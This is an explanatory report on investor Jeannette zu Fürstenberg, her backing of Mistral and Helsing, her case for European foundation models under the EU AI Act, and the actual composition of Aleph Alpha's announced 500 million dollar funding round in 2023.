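# Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, Aleph Alpha and the case for European-owned AI models

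## Who invested in Aleph Alpha and what Jeannette zu Fürstenberg backed

Jeannette zu Fürstenberg is a German venture capitalist who co-founded the Berlin firm La Famiglia in 2016 and now runs the European business of General Catalyst, a large American venture firm. She argues publicly that Europe needs strong AI models and AI companies of its own. Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, was for several years Germany's best-known attempt to build such models, but neither of her firms appears in its published lists of investors. She instead backed Mistral, a Paris developer of large AI models, early and openly. Aleph Alpha's history is still relevant to her argument because the company attempted much of what she wants European companies to do.

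A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A frontier model is a foundation model that competes with the most capable models of its time, so it can lose that status within a year as better models are released. Equity is money that an investor pays to a company in exchange for shares. Start-ups usually raise it in rounds, beginning with a seed round, and the first two large rounds after that are called Series A and Series B.

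"Sovereign AI" is a loose term that generally means AI a country or organisation can use and control without depending on a foreign company or government. A customer can easily control the data, the machines or the company that makes the model without controlling the other two. "European-owned" is narrower and means that European people or companies hold the majority of a company's shares and votes. A company with its offices and servers in Europe may not meet that condition.

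### La Famiglia and General Catalyst

Zu Fürstenberg comes from an industrial family, and that background shaped La Famiglia. Her mother's side owns Krohne, which makes measuring instruments. La Famiglia invested in early-stage technology companies, mostly ones that sold to large old industries or threatened them. Its money came from corporations and from entrepreneurs of both "the old and new economy", according to Milken Institute's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*. The start-ups it backed could therefore expect introductions to industrial companies that might become their first customers.

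General Catalyst announced in October 2023 that it would combine with La Famiglia. General Catalyst's *Our Growing Family* (2023) mentions earlier joint investments, including in the payments company Stripe, the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition and the defence company Helsing. General Catalyst wanted to base a worldwide seed programme on the way La Famiglia worked with founders, while zu Fürstenberg wanted larger sums to invest. Lewin's *General Catalyst partner and Helsing, Mistral board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg* (2024) quotes her as saying that Europe needs "more scaled capital" to close its productivity gap with the United States, and that she had been sad to see companies "float away" after the seed stage. A small fund can buy a stake early, but it has little to contribute once a company starts raising hundreds of millions.

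General Catalyst could supply that. It had more than $33 billion under management by 2025, according to a Sifted article reposted by BeBeez. The article also reports that Judith Dada, who had run La Famiglia with zu Fürstenberg, announced her departure in the summer of 2024, shortly after the merger closed, and that nearly all of the original investment team had also left or was about to. One investor close to General Catalyst thought the point of the merger had been to get zu Fürstenberg herself. Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's chief executive, attributed the departures partly to people wanting to do only seed investing. The merger gave zu Fürstenberg much more money to invest. Her review of the first two years, General Catalyst's *From La Famiglia to GC Famiglia* (2025), puts the firm's spending in Europe at more than $1.8 billion in that fund cycle. She is now president and managing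 director.

### Aleph Alpha and its investors

Jonas Andrulis, who had already started other AI companies, founded Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach in 2019. UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021) describes their plan to train large models like OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on computers inside the European Union. Customers would use an API to send requests to the models from their own software. In 2021, then, the company was offering sovereignty in the form of control over data and the location of computation. It also promised that developers could decide for themselves which values a model should follow.

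Aleph Alpha called its language models Luminous and sold them to businesses and public authorities. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2023) says Luminous performs on a par with the world's leading language models and is much more efficient. The American computer maker was explaining why it had just invested, so this is the opinion of an investor.

Aleph Alpha's seed round dates from November 2020. EU-Startups' *Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha raises €5.3 million* (2021) reported it two months later, with a warning that Europe risked falling behind in general-purpose AI as it had in cloud computing. Two of the three funds involved, LEA Partners and 468 Capital, had never made a larger seed investment. The Series A of July 2021 brought the total to 28.3 million euros, a respectable sum for a young German software company but a small one for a company that meant to keep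 up with OpenAI.

The Series B was much larger. Aleph Alpha (2023) announced on 6 November 2023 that it had raised more than $500 million from seven new investors and existing ones, a total that included research funding and business commitments as well as share purchases. A year later, Deutsche Bank's venture arm also bought shares. At the time, the bank was also taking part in a pilot project with Creance.ai, a joint venture of Aleph Alpha and the accounting firm PwC Germany, to check its contracts with technology suppliers against a new EU regulation.

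| Round | Date | Sum announced | Investors named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | November 2020 | €5.3 million | LEA Partners, 468 Capital, Cavalry Ventures | EU-Startups |
| Series A | July 2021 | €23 million | Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners, with the three seed investors | UVC Partners |
| Series B | November 2023 | More than $500 million, not all of it equity | Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), Bosch Ventures and Schwarz Group as leaders; Christ&Company Consulting, HPE, SAP, Burda Principal Investments | Aleph Alpha |
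| Later investment | November 2024 | None given | Deutsche Bank | Deutsche Bank |

Aleph Alpha's early money came from venture funds. In 2023 the new investors were mostly German corporations: an engineering group, a software company, a media house, and the retail group behind the supermarkets Lidl and Kaufland. HPE was the only American company among the seven new investors. Earlier backers also stayed in, and UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha raises follow-on investment of more than half a billion* (2023) describes the fund's contribution to the Series B as substantial. La Famiglia's absence is a little odd, since established German industry was paying for a German start-up and hoping to use its products, which is very nearly the arrangement La Famiglia existed to bring about.

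The heise online article *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha* reports that Schwarz Group also agreed to buy Bosch Ventures' stake outside the funding rounds, for an undisclosed price. By then, Andrulis no longer held a position in the company but remained its largest shareholder.

### Whether she held a stake

Neither La Famiglia nor General Catalyst is listed as an investor in any of these rounds. How much that proves depends on how complete each list is. The Series B announcement is the best evidence, because Aleph Alpha stated how many new investors there were and named all of them. Any unnamed investor would have to be an existing one, and the 2021 announcements had already named the funds in that group. The databases are much less useful. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha*, for example, omits HPE, Burda and Christ&Company, all of which Aleph Alpha had named, so absence from that page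 alone would mean little.

TeaserClub's *La Famiglia* counts 105 transactions by the fund, from an urban-farming company in 2016 to Parloa, which makes customer-service software, in 2024. The deals it describes don't include Aleph Alpha, but they also omit Stripe, which General Catalyst says it backed together with La Famiglia. Tech.eu counts 39 European companies in the fund's portfolio. NFX's *Jeannette Fürstenberg*, a database entry on her personally, lists Mistral but not Helsing, though she sits on the boards of both. These records are too incomplete to establish whether she or the fund invested in Aleph Alpha.

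Her own accounts of her career carry more weight, since an investor usually has good reason to advertise a stake in a famous company. General Catalyst's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, her official profile, lists Deel, Forto, Helsing, Mistral and Personio as early successes. London Tech Week's *Jeannette Zu Furstenburg* gives a longer selection that includes the American chip designer Groq. Neither mentions Aleph Alpha. Investors may leave out their disappointments, however, and by late 2024 many people considered Aleph Alpha one, so the company's announcements of 2021 and 2023 should count for more than any profile written afterwards. Zu Fürstenberg does not mention Aleph Alpha in the 2024 interview or her 2025 review, and she has no known public remarks that name the company.

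None of this rules out an undisclosed or indirect holding. She might have invested privately, as she did in Helsing in 2021 when rules on military investments kept La Famiglia out, and a list of the fund's deals would not show such an investment. General Catalyst also invests in other European venture funds, which zu Fürstenberg's review does not name, and any of them could own shares in a company that General Catalyst never invested in directly. Or someone might have bought shares from an earlier holder, as Schwarz Group did from Bosch. There is no positive evidence for any of these possibilities. She was probably not an investor in Aleph Alpha, and any claim that she was would need documentary evidence.

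Zu Fürstenberg had an indirect connection to Aleph Alpha in 2023 through the media company Burda. Burda's chief executive signed the open letter on European AI rules that she promoted that year, and in November its investment arm joined Aleph Alpha's Series B. Two other Aleph Alpha investors, SAP and Deutsche Bank, later joined the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of companies and investors that General Catalyst leads. Such overlaps are more or less expected among large German companies interested in AI. They make it likely that she and some of Aleph Alpha's shareholders agreed about policy, but they aren't evidence of where she invested.

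### Mistral and Helsing

NFX records zu Fürstenberg's participation in Mistral's $110 million seed round in June 2023 and its $410 million Series A that December, and TeaserClub lists La Famiglia in both. She also joined Mistral's board. The size of these rounds shows why she wanted a larger firm behind her. NFX gives her usual range at La Famiglia as $100,000 to $5 million, and if she kept to it, the fund supplied less than a twentieth of the seed round. General Catalyst later made what Taneja calls a large investment in Mistral. He told Sifted that the AI industry serving Europe's existing businesses "has to be local", and that this was one of the main reasons for buying La Famiglia.

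Aleph Alpha's Series B came between Mistral's two rounds of 2023. There is no evidence that Aleph Alpha ever offered zu Fürstenberg shares or that she declined any, so the timing doesn't show that she compared the two companies and chose Mistral. A fund that has just backed one model developer may well avoid its nearest rival as a matter of course.

Helsing, her other prominent European AI investment, makes software that connects military equipment from different manufacturers and helps to operate it, rather than general-purpose models. It has since begun to build drones. La Famiglia joined its Series B in 2023. By early 2025 General Catalyst owned roughly 12% of the company, according to the article that BeBeez reposted, at a valuation of about five billion euros. That would make the stake worth some 600 million euros, more than twenty times what Aleph Alpha had raised in its first two rounds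 combined.

Zu Fürstenberg presents Mistral and Helsing as contributions to European sovereignty, and in one sense they are, since they have their headquarters, founders and much of their engineering in Europe. But General Catalyst is an American firm, so its shares in the two companies are not European-owned in the strict sense, even though a German in Berlin manages them.

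## Her argument for European foundation models, premise by premise

Zu Fürstenberg set out much of her argument in a 2023 open letter about the draft EU AI Act. She organised the letter with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, according to Mukherjee (2023). They published it on 30 June, as *Artificial Intelligence* in English and *Künstliche Intelligenz* in German. More than 150 people signed, most of them executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Deutsche Telekom. The signatories included Mistral's three founders but nobody from Aleph Alpha.

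### What the letter asked for and what it conceded

Earlier that month the European Parliament had adopted a version of the Act with new duties for developers of foundation models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, as Krempl and Hahn explain in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. The Verge's *European companies claim the EU’s AI Act could ‘jeopardise technological sovereignty’* (2023) adds that they would have to register their models and disclose copyrighted training data. These duties applied whatever the model was for. O told Mukherjee that the main complaint was Parliament's shift from regulating uses of AI according to their risk to regulating the technology itself.

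The signatories wanted the law to set only broad principles. Under their proposal, an EU-level body of experts would turn these into requirements and revise them as the technology changed. Europe and the United States would also agree on a binding common framework. The signatories made concessions too. The English text says that a duty of care in model development, standard labelling of AI-generated content and safety tests before release "must be enforced". The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU’s new AI rules* (2023) took this as support for mandatory testing.

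The German text is weaker here. It has transparency where the English has a duty of care, and it says that one must of course "examine" (*prüfen*) the three measures. But the German is stronger on the danger of regulation. In English the new rules "could" drive companies and investors away, while in German they very probably will. It's hard to know which wording the organisers meant.

### The four premises

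The letter is short, and zu Fürstenberg has added to it since in interviews, a book and a General Catalyst report. Her case for European foundation models needs four premises:

1. Regions with the most capable language models gain a decisive economic and cultural advantage. The letter states this outright.
2. Depending on foreign models is costly or dangerous. The letter only hints at this when it mentions "technological sovereignty", and the fuller version dates from 2025.
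3. Europe has the talent and the industry to build competitive models if capital follows. Zu Fürstenberg spoke about talent in a separate statement in 2023, and about industry and capital later.
4. Strict rules on foundation models would drive companies and capital away. The letter states this too.

If all four premises hold, Europe should want its own model developers and write rules that let them grow. The premises do not imply that Europeans must own those developers, and she does not argue this.

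### Premise 1: whether the best models decide who wins

The signatories compared generative AI to the internet and the silicon chip and predicted a "decisive competitive advantage" for states with the most powerful language models. They also expected models to affect culture by replacing search engines and becoming people's everyday assistants.

The comparison with chips does not help them much. Plenty of countries have grown rich by using chips made by others, and the same could be true of language models. Zu Fürstenberg has moved some way towards this view. In October 2024, around the time Aleph Alpha was retreating from frontier models, she told Lewin that Germany's medium-sized companies were eager to use AI but lacked the engineers to adopt it. She called fitting models to the needs of a given industry "a very promising path, especially for Europe". One way to do that is fine-tuning,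 or training an existing model further on narrower material, which costs far less than building a new one.

Her book *Wie gut wir sind, zeigt sich in Krisenzeiten*, written with the journalist Inge Kloepfer, followed from Piper Verlag in January 2025. In an accompanying interview, she says that Europe's chance is to combine established industry with AI, and that its strength does not lie in mass consumer business. She thinks three of the world's ten largest technology companies could be European by 2040. She had given Lewin a deadline of ten years.

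In February 2025 her firm launched the EU AI Champions Initiative with more than 60 European companies. General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) lists "leading in applied AI" among its aims, which means adapting existing models to particular industries. Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* attributes the same phrase to her personally. Judging by the headline of Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Princess President Wants Europe to Embrace AI* (2026), she was still urging Europeans to use AI a year later.

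She has not given up on foundation models. General Catalyst's report *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), for which she wrote the foreword, counts them as critical infrastructure, along with energy and semiconductor manufacturing. But it does so because industry will need "sustained access to frontier models and tools", and in the foreword she accepts that "we cannot compete in every domain". Access to the best models is a much more modest aim than building them. If access is enough, the advantage goes to whoever uses AI well, and Europe needs its own developers only if it can't rely on foreign ones.

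There is still a case for the bolder version. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Europe had 24 months to secure a meaningful share of the value AI creates, or it would spend the next decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers (French Tech Journal, *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, 2026). General Catalyst likewise points to cloud computing, where Europe became a customer and much of the profit went abroad. Whether AI suppliers can make similar profits depends on how much they can charge, and so far competition has pushed prices down sharply. General Catalyst itself reports that the price of running models fell more than a hundredfold in two years. This suggests that users are keeping a good part of the gain.

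### Premise 2: what happened in June 2026

Until 2026 the danger of depending on foreign models was mostly hypothetical. On 12 June that year, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

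European politicians noticed, and AI sovereignty dominated the G7 summit in Evian and, a few days later, the VivaTech fair in Paris, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a member of the executive board of Germany's central bank, said in the Bundesbank's *Interview with Fritzi Köhler-Geib* that the blocked models were an example of Europe's weakness. On 22 June, while the models were still unavailable, zu Fürstenberg was due to speak at an event of the German industry federation BDI, in a session titled "Sovereignty made by Europe".

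The episode is good evidence that a foreign government can take a model away from its users. A European company that kept all its data in Frankfurt could still have lost access. But the episode is weaker evidence that Europe must train models itself. The interruption lasted 19 days and affected two models from one supplier, so a customer with a second supplier could presumably have carried on. A company can also protect itself with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because no government can recall a copy already on the company's own machines. This works just as well with a model from Meta or Alibaba. General Catalyst's report names both, along with Mistral and others, as drivers of an open ecosystem that makes customers less dependent on any one vendor.

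But if American and Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, or their governments made them stop, European users would have only the copies they had already downloaded, which would be well behind after a year or so. Somebody in Europe would then have to train a successor. This seems to be the best reason for wanting a European developer, and that developer would only need to be capable of producing a decent model, even if it didn't lead the world.

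Such a company would still need foreign chips. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, conceded that Europe has no equivalent of the advanced, mostly American chips that AI runs on, according to Gerut's *‘Getting control where we can’* (2026). Europe imports 80% of its IT infrastructure and technology, according to Bundesbank (2026). A government prepared to withhold models could also withhold chips. But chips already in a data centre keep working, whereas a model that runs on its developer's servers can be cut off overnight. A European developer would therefore give Europe more time in a dispute, perhaps years, but would not make it independent.

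### Premise 3: talent, industry and capital

Zu Fürstenberg is most confident about talent. In her 2023 statement, which The Verge printed, she described "key European talent leaving US companies to develop technology in Europe". In the book she recalls deciding to look for people who had grown up in Europe and knew the big American companies from the inside, so she could help bring some of them back. When the Initiative began, she said Europe had the talent, capital and industrial base it needed, according to Valve World Expo's *EU AI Champions Initiative launched*.

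Some of the supporting claims are too strong. She tells her publisher that Europe has the largest pool of technological talent in the world, while her firm's report says only that Europe's top scientists are on a par with those of the United States. The report also credits Europe's experts with nine of the ten leading open-source frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of companies behind such models, which includes Meta and three Chinese developers.

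Capital is the weak point, as La Famiglia's merger with an American firm shows. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), funding for young AI companies is about equal in Europe and America in the early stages, but about six times larger in America in the later stages, which is roughly when a model developer begins to need very large sums.

Mistral is the best test so far. In September 2026 it raised three billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, the largest equity round any European technology company had completed. Technologist's *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (2026) still judged it to be far behind the leading American companies in both money and model capability. Capital did follow, but it has not produced a frontier model.

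One answer, stressed in General Catalyst's report, is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. This helps Europeans catch up with last year's frontier, but richer competitors can use the same cheaper methods to advance the frontier. Paul Murphy, an early investor in Mistral, gave a different answer to Butcher (2026), in *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned”*. He said that it was more important to meet businesses' actual needs and provide a Western counterpart to China's open-weight models, and that chasing OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks was irrelevant.

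That plan may well be sensible for a company, but it conflicts with the signatories' 2023 claim that the most powerful models decide which regions prosper. If Europe does need the best models, it has not yet shown that it can build them, and if it only needs good ones that it controls, the advantage at stake is smaller than the letter suggested.

Supporters of European technology often cite Airbus as proof that a late entrant can succeed. The Bundesbank makes this comparison, noting that a Franco-German consortium set out in 1970 to catch up in aircraft and was a lasting success by the 1990s at the latest. AI leaves much less time to catch up, however, because a frontier model is out of date within a year or so, while an airliner sells for decades. In November 2026 a group including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2023 letter, asked the EU for a dedicated AI allocation in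 its next long-term budget, according to Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026), which suggests they do not expect private money to be enough.

### Premise 4: whether strict rules drive companies away

Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, answered the letter the day it appeared. He told Mukherjee that the draft already contained the letter's suggestions and that the signatories had not read the text carefully. To The Verge he described "a light regulatory regime that asks for transparency". This understated his bill, which also included a duty to look for risks and reduce them.

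Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of AI, told Fortune that without the new rules the whole burden of compliance would fall on the companies that develop and use AI products, and that this was more likely to stifle innovation. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, largely agreed with the signatories. He said Google has "an armada of lawyers", while a start-up might think twice about doing anything, or about doing it in Europe. His version of the premise is more plausible than the letter's. If he is right, Europe will have fewer new companies, which is harder to notice than existing ones leaving.

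The departures have not happened on any visible scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened in May 2023 to pull ChatGPT out of Europe but soon withdrew the threat. The Act became law in August 2024, Mistral stayed in Paris, and by November 2026 investment in European start-ups had reached $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026). Nobody can say how much more investment there would have been without the Act. The Act also has not been fully tested, because several important parts had yet to take effect in mid-2025. Lawmakers have since negotiated over a package of amendments that civil-society groups oppose in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

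The final Act does put obligations on model developers. According to Fortune (2025), a group of EU lawmakers complained in March 2025 that a draft code of practice presented some of these as "entirely voluntary" when the Act made them mandatory. They included tests of whether a model could enable large-scale discrimination or spread disinformation. The English version of the 2023 letter had called for authorities to enforce safety testing, so the Act and the letter are fairly similar on this point.

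The Initiative nevertheless organised another letter in July 2025, in which the heads of 44 large companies asked for a two-year pause (CGTN, *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act*, 2025). By then the complaint was mainly about unclear and overlapping rules. According to General Catalyst's report, companies can't tell which risk category they belong to, and a start-up selling across the EU faces 27 national compliance regimes. The report proposes that model developers supply documentation and that most oversight focus on particular applications. It also accepts that regulation can create trust and so become an advantage for European companies. This argument is more careful than the 2023 one, and a company can agree with all of it without having considered leaving.

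### Four senses of sovereignty

Sovereign AI can mean that data stays in Europe, that Europeans own the company, that no foreign law can cut off access, or that people in Europe can build the model. Mistral does well on data because customers can run its open-weight models in their own buildings and keep their data there, regardless of who Mistral's shareholders are.

Mistral's ownership is less clear. Samsung, a South Korean company, led the September 2026 funding round. KIberblick's *Mistral* (2026) lists the other main participants as the American firms PSG Equity and Advent, funds managed by BlackRock, the state of Luxembourg, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose investors include the European Commission. At the announced valuation, three billion euros buys about a seventh of the company. The list doesn't show how the votes are divided, so Mistral may or may not be European-owned in the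 strict sense.

Legally, Washington could not simply order Mistral, a French company, to withdraw a model as it ordered Anthropic to do. Mistral's American minority shareholder doesn't change that, but its use of American chips might, since the United States can restrict their export. Mistral can also clearly build models, but its reliance on those chips limits how independently it can do so.

General Catalyst neither stores customers' data nor trains models, so only its ownership and the law it falls under are relevant, and both are American. This matters most when a company is sold. Venture funds have to sell their shares eventually, and an American buyer could bring a European developer under American law, even if its staff were all European. According to Fortune's 2026 commentary, 73% of the lead investors in later-stage funding for European AI companies are American, and its author expects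 "American exits" to follow. Ownership may make little difference to users from day to day, but it affects whether the other kinds of control will last.

Zu Fürstenberg has not made European ownership a condition. The letter uses the phrase "European Foundation Models" without defining it. Her firm's report recommends, in the same sentence, measures to strengthen AI sovereignty and to encourage foreign direct investment. The Initiative, whose backers include the American firms KKR and Blackstone, announced plans to invest 150 billion euros over five years (RAND, *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course*, 2025). *Is the European founders' renaissance real?*, an opinion piece by Dechant and zu Fürstenberg (2025), praises founders who treat Europe as a mission as well as a market. She seems to consider a company European because of its founders, location and purpose. That view is defensible,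 but it does not account for the possibility that the company is sold.

### Her financial interest

Tudorache said in 2023 that the signatories had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest". He named nobody, but the description fits zu Fürstenberg. La Famiglia had joined Mistral's seed round that same month, and lighter rules for foundation models would have made the investment more valuable. The list of signatories gives her position at La Famiglia but doesn't mention its stake in Mistral. It also includes Mistral's founders and people from Helsing, Forto and Personio, three companies that her own profile counts among her early successes. In the book she also mentions an unnamed Paris start-up, founded by three young Frenchmen, in which she first invested personally. It is almost certainly Mistral.

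Her interest has grown since. General Catalyst's report recommends that governments set aside large procurement budgets for emerging AI companies, and its examples of success include Mistral, Helsing and Applied Intuition, all of which the firm has invested in. The Initiative now has over 140 members, according to her General Catalyst biography for the BDI event. Few investors have her access to the people who decide on rules and budgets. In November 2025 she sat with Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz at a meeting with investors during a summit on technological sovereignty, as a photograph in Neuhann's *KI* shows.

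None of this makes her premises false. Many signatories, such as the heads of Carrefour and Siemens, were more likely to buy language models than to sell them, and she may have invested in Mistral because she already believed the argument. But her financial interest is a reason to give little weight to claims that rest mainly on her word, such as the size of Europe's talent pool, and more to events she had no part in, such as the American export controls. Her interest probably matters most to the definition of "European", because General Catalyst's money supports European sovereignty on her definition but would undermine it if sovereignty required European owners.

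## What the 500 million dollar round of 2023 consisted of

On 6 November 2023, four months after zu Fürstenberg and her fellow signatories warned that strict rules would drive investors out of Europe, Aleph Alpha announced by far the largest funding round in its history. The company had 61 employees at the time. Andrulis appeared in Berlin with Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, and put the total at more than $500 million. Habeck called it extremely important for Europe to have its own sovereignty in AI, by which he seems to have meant its own AI companies. If Europe had the best regulation but no European companies, he said, "we haven't won much". The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023) noted that nearly all the money was European, apart from a small contribution by HPE.

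Less than a quarter of the $500 million was equity, and most of the rest was never going to Aleph Alpha itself. Many journalists nevertheless took the figure at face value. The Decoder's *Aleph Alpha raises more than $500 million in Series B financing round*, for instance, concluded that the company had "out-funded" Mistral.

### What the backers stood to gain

Schwarz Group and Bosch wanted to use the product. Schwarz has a cloud service and a cybersecurity business, and a head of its digital division said in Aleph Alpha's announcement that the technology would improve services for the group's own companies and for outside customers. Bosch planned to build it into software for employees and customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (2023). If the software worked, both could benefit from the deal even if their shares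 in Aleph Alpha never rose in value.

HPE stood to sell computers. Aleph Alpha trained Luminous on an HPE supercomputer, and in June 2023 HPE chose Luminous as the basis for a new private cloud service for language models. The two companies were already installing a system at a government agency that didn't want its documents to leave the building.

The chipmaker Intel also offered money. Aleph Alpha turned it down to focus on German investors, according to people familiar with the plans cited in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement outside Silicon Valley* (Bergen, 2024). Andrulis would not discuss the offer but said he preferred a deal that didn't oblige the company to buy computing power from its investors.

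The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a charity created by the owner of Schwarz Group, had regional and political aims. It had helped to start Ipai, an AI business park in Heilbronn, and wanted the park to secure Germany's digital independence, as Nemitz (2023) reported that August in *Aleph Alpha and Ipai establish strategic partnership for AI research*. A partnership with the country's best-known model developer would help to make Heilbronn better known. The existing venture funds had the simplest interest, since they needed their shares to rise in value.

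### The breakdown

In June 2024 the German journalist Thomas Knüwer questioned the $500 million figure, and in July the business magazine *Capital* published internal numbers that largely supported him. That month Aleph Alpha gave the start-up magazine *Gründerszene* a breakdown of the sum, which The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) reports.

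| Kind of money | Sum | Share of total | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | €110 million | 23% | Aleph Alpha |
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% | Aleph Alpha Research |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% | Aleph Alpha |
| Total | €470 million | 100% | |

At the time, 470 million euros was worth slightly more than $500 million, so the announced total was correct if one counts everything.

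According to Bergen, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation promised the research money as a ten-year grant. Aleph Alpha had credited Ipai in 2023 and later spoke of "the investor consortium". Most likely, the foundation pays and the money passes through Ipai, which it helped to set up.

There is no sign that the federal government also contributed, despite Habeck's presence. Aleph Alpha declared no public grants above 10,000 euros for 2023 in the German parliament's lobbying register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The entry covers only Aleph Alpha, however, and the state of Baden-Württemberg had promised Ipai up to 50 million euros in start-up funding.

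The non-profit IPAI Foundation owns Aleph Alpha Research, according to Aleph Alpha's *Lighthouse for sovereign AI development in Germany* (2024), although press reports tend to call it a subsidiary of Aleph Alpha. Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder, runs the research company, and the two companies work closely together. But the research money belongs to an organisation that Aleph Alpha's shareholders don't control.

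### What each kind of money was good for

A company can spend money raised as equity on almost anything, including computers, salaries, a sales office abroad or an experiment that fails, and never has to pay it back. In return, investors get votes and a share of the proceeds if the company is sold. A source who had seen the terms of the deal told Knüwer that investors received about 20% of the shares for about $100 million, which would value the whole company at roughly $500 million.

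Aleph Alpha gave up no shares for the research grant, but it couldn't use the money to pay salespeople or cover losses. According to the company, the grant came without conditions, except that only Aleph Alpha Research could spend it. Aleph Alpha has the exclusive right to sell whatever the researchers produce. It agreed to give the non-profit significant parts of its language model for non-commercial research, according to Osborne Clarke (2023), the law firm that advised it. The researchers also agreed to make their models, algorithms and training code freely available for research and education.

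Spread evenly over ten years, the grant comes to 30 million euros a year. That is generous for a research institute, but a company can't put it into one very large training run. The researchers didn't intend to do that either. Weinbach and his chief research officer said in 2024 that they would develop applications for particular fields rather than aim for "impressive results on generic benchmarks".

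Aleph Alpha called the 60 million euros in order commitments "preconsumption licenses", which apparently means that customers agreed in advance to pay for a certain amount of use. To earn this money, the company had to deliver working software, and only what was left after the cost of doing so could pay for new models. Guaranteed orders make it easier to plan and hire, but these were weaker evidence of demand than ordinary sales would have been, because the customers were also shareholders who wanted the company to succeed.

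### The dispute over the headline figure

Knüwer objected that licence sales are revenue, and that a funding round normally means selling shares for capital. The magazine *Capital* had seen Aleph Alpha's unpublished accounts for 2023. *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*, Aussiedlerbote's English version of the magazine's investigation, reports that less than 110 million euros had come in. A presentation for investors also showed that the company had originally sought only $100 million. By that standard the equity round was a success, so the inflated headline seems rather unnecessary.

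The company's answers changed over time. In early 2024 Andrulis told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that all the money would arrive and that nobody had inflated the sum, for example with computing power. In June the company declined to comment on Knüwer's criticism. When *Capital* asked in July, a spokesperson pointed to two newspaper articles from 2023. *Handelsblatt* had reported that more than 300 million euros would go into the research partnership with Ipai over ten years and that Aleph Alpha would benefit indirectly. The *Financial Times* had reported in November that only a quarter of the package was equity. Andre Retterath, who chaired the board, later told Bergen that the unusual structure made a valuation hard to calculate and called the deal "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI.

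The defence is partly fair. Aleph Alpha's original announcement mentioned the research investment, the licences and the "joint business development", and readers of the *Financial Times* could have known the rough split from the start. But the company presented the whole package as money raised in a Series B and took eight months to publish the three sums. Anyone who compared the headline figure with another start-up's funding round would have overestimated Aleph Alpha's new equity more than fourfold. Andrulis's assurance that all the money would arrive can only be true over ten years, and most of it would go to a company he didn't own.

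### The supposed round of June 2023

According to some accounts, Aleph Alpha raised another 100 million euros or more in the summer of 2023, which would nearly double the equity it raised that year. The Next Web mentions such a round in June with the chipmaker Nvidia among the backers. GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency, lists a completed Series B of 150 million euros with Intel, Nvidia and SAP.

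Both probably go back to a *Handelsblatt* report of 30 June. Anishchuk (2023) summarised that report the same day in *German AI Startup Aleph Alpha to Get Backing from Intel, SAP*, writing that Intel planned to lead a Series B of more than 100 million euros and contribute 25 million, with SAP adding around 10 million and Nvidia also taking part. Of the three, only SAP was among the investors that Aleph Alpha named in November. Bloomberg's *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023) also lists the 23 million euros raised in 2021 as the company's previous round.

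Judging by Aleph Alpha's accounts, the June report almost certainly described an early version of the round that the company announced in November. A German balance sheet has an item called the capital reserve, which mainly records what shareholders have paid for their shares above the nominal value. Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* lists a capital reserve of 138.5 million euros for the end of 2024. The seed round, the Series A and the equity part of the Series B add up to 5.3 + 23 + 110 = 138.3 million. The match is approximate, because the announced sums are rounded and Deutsche Bank invested in late 2024, but another 100 million would have made the reserve much larger.

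### Mistral's money in the same year

Mistral raised 105 million and 385 million euros in its two rounds of 2023, or 490 million in seven months, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral AI confirms €385M Series A funding round* (2023). The two companies' announced totals for the year were almost the same. In early November they were also about level on equity, with 110 million euros from Aleph Alpha's new round and 105 million from Mistral's first, but Mistral's second round put it far ahead five weeks later.

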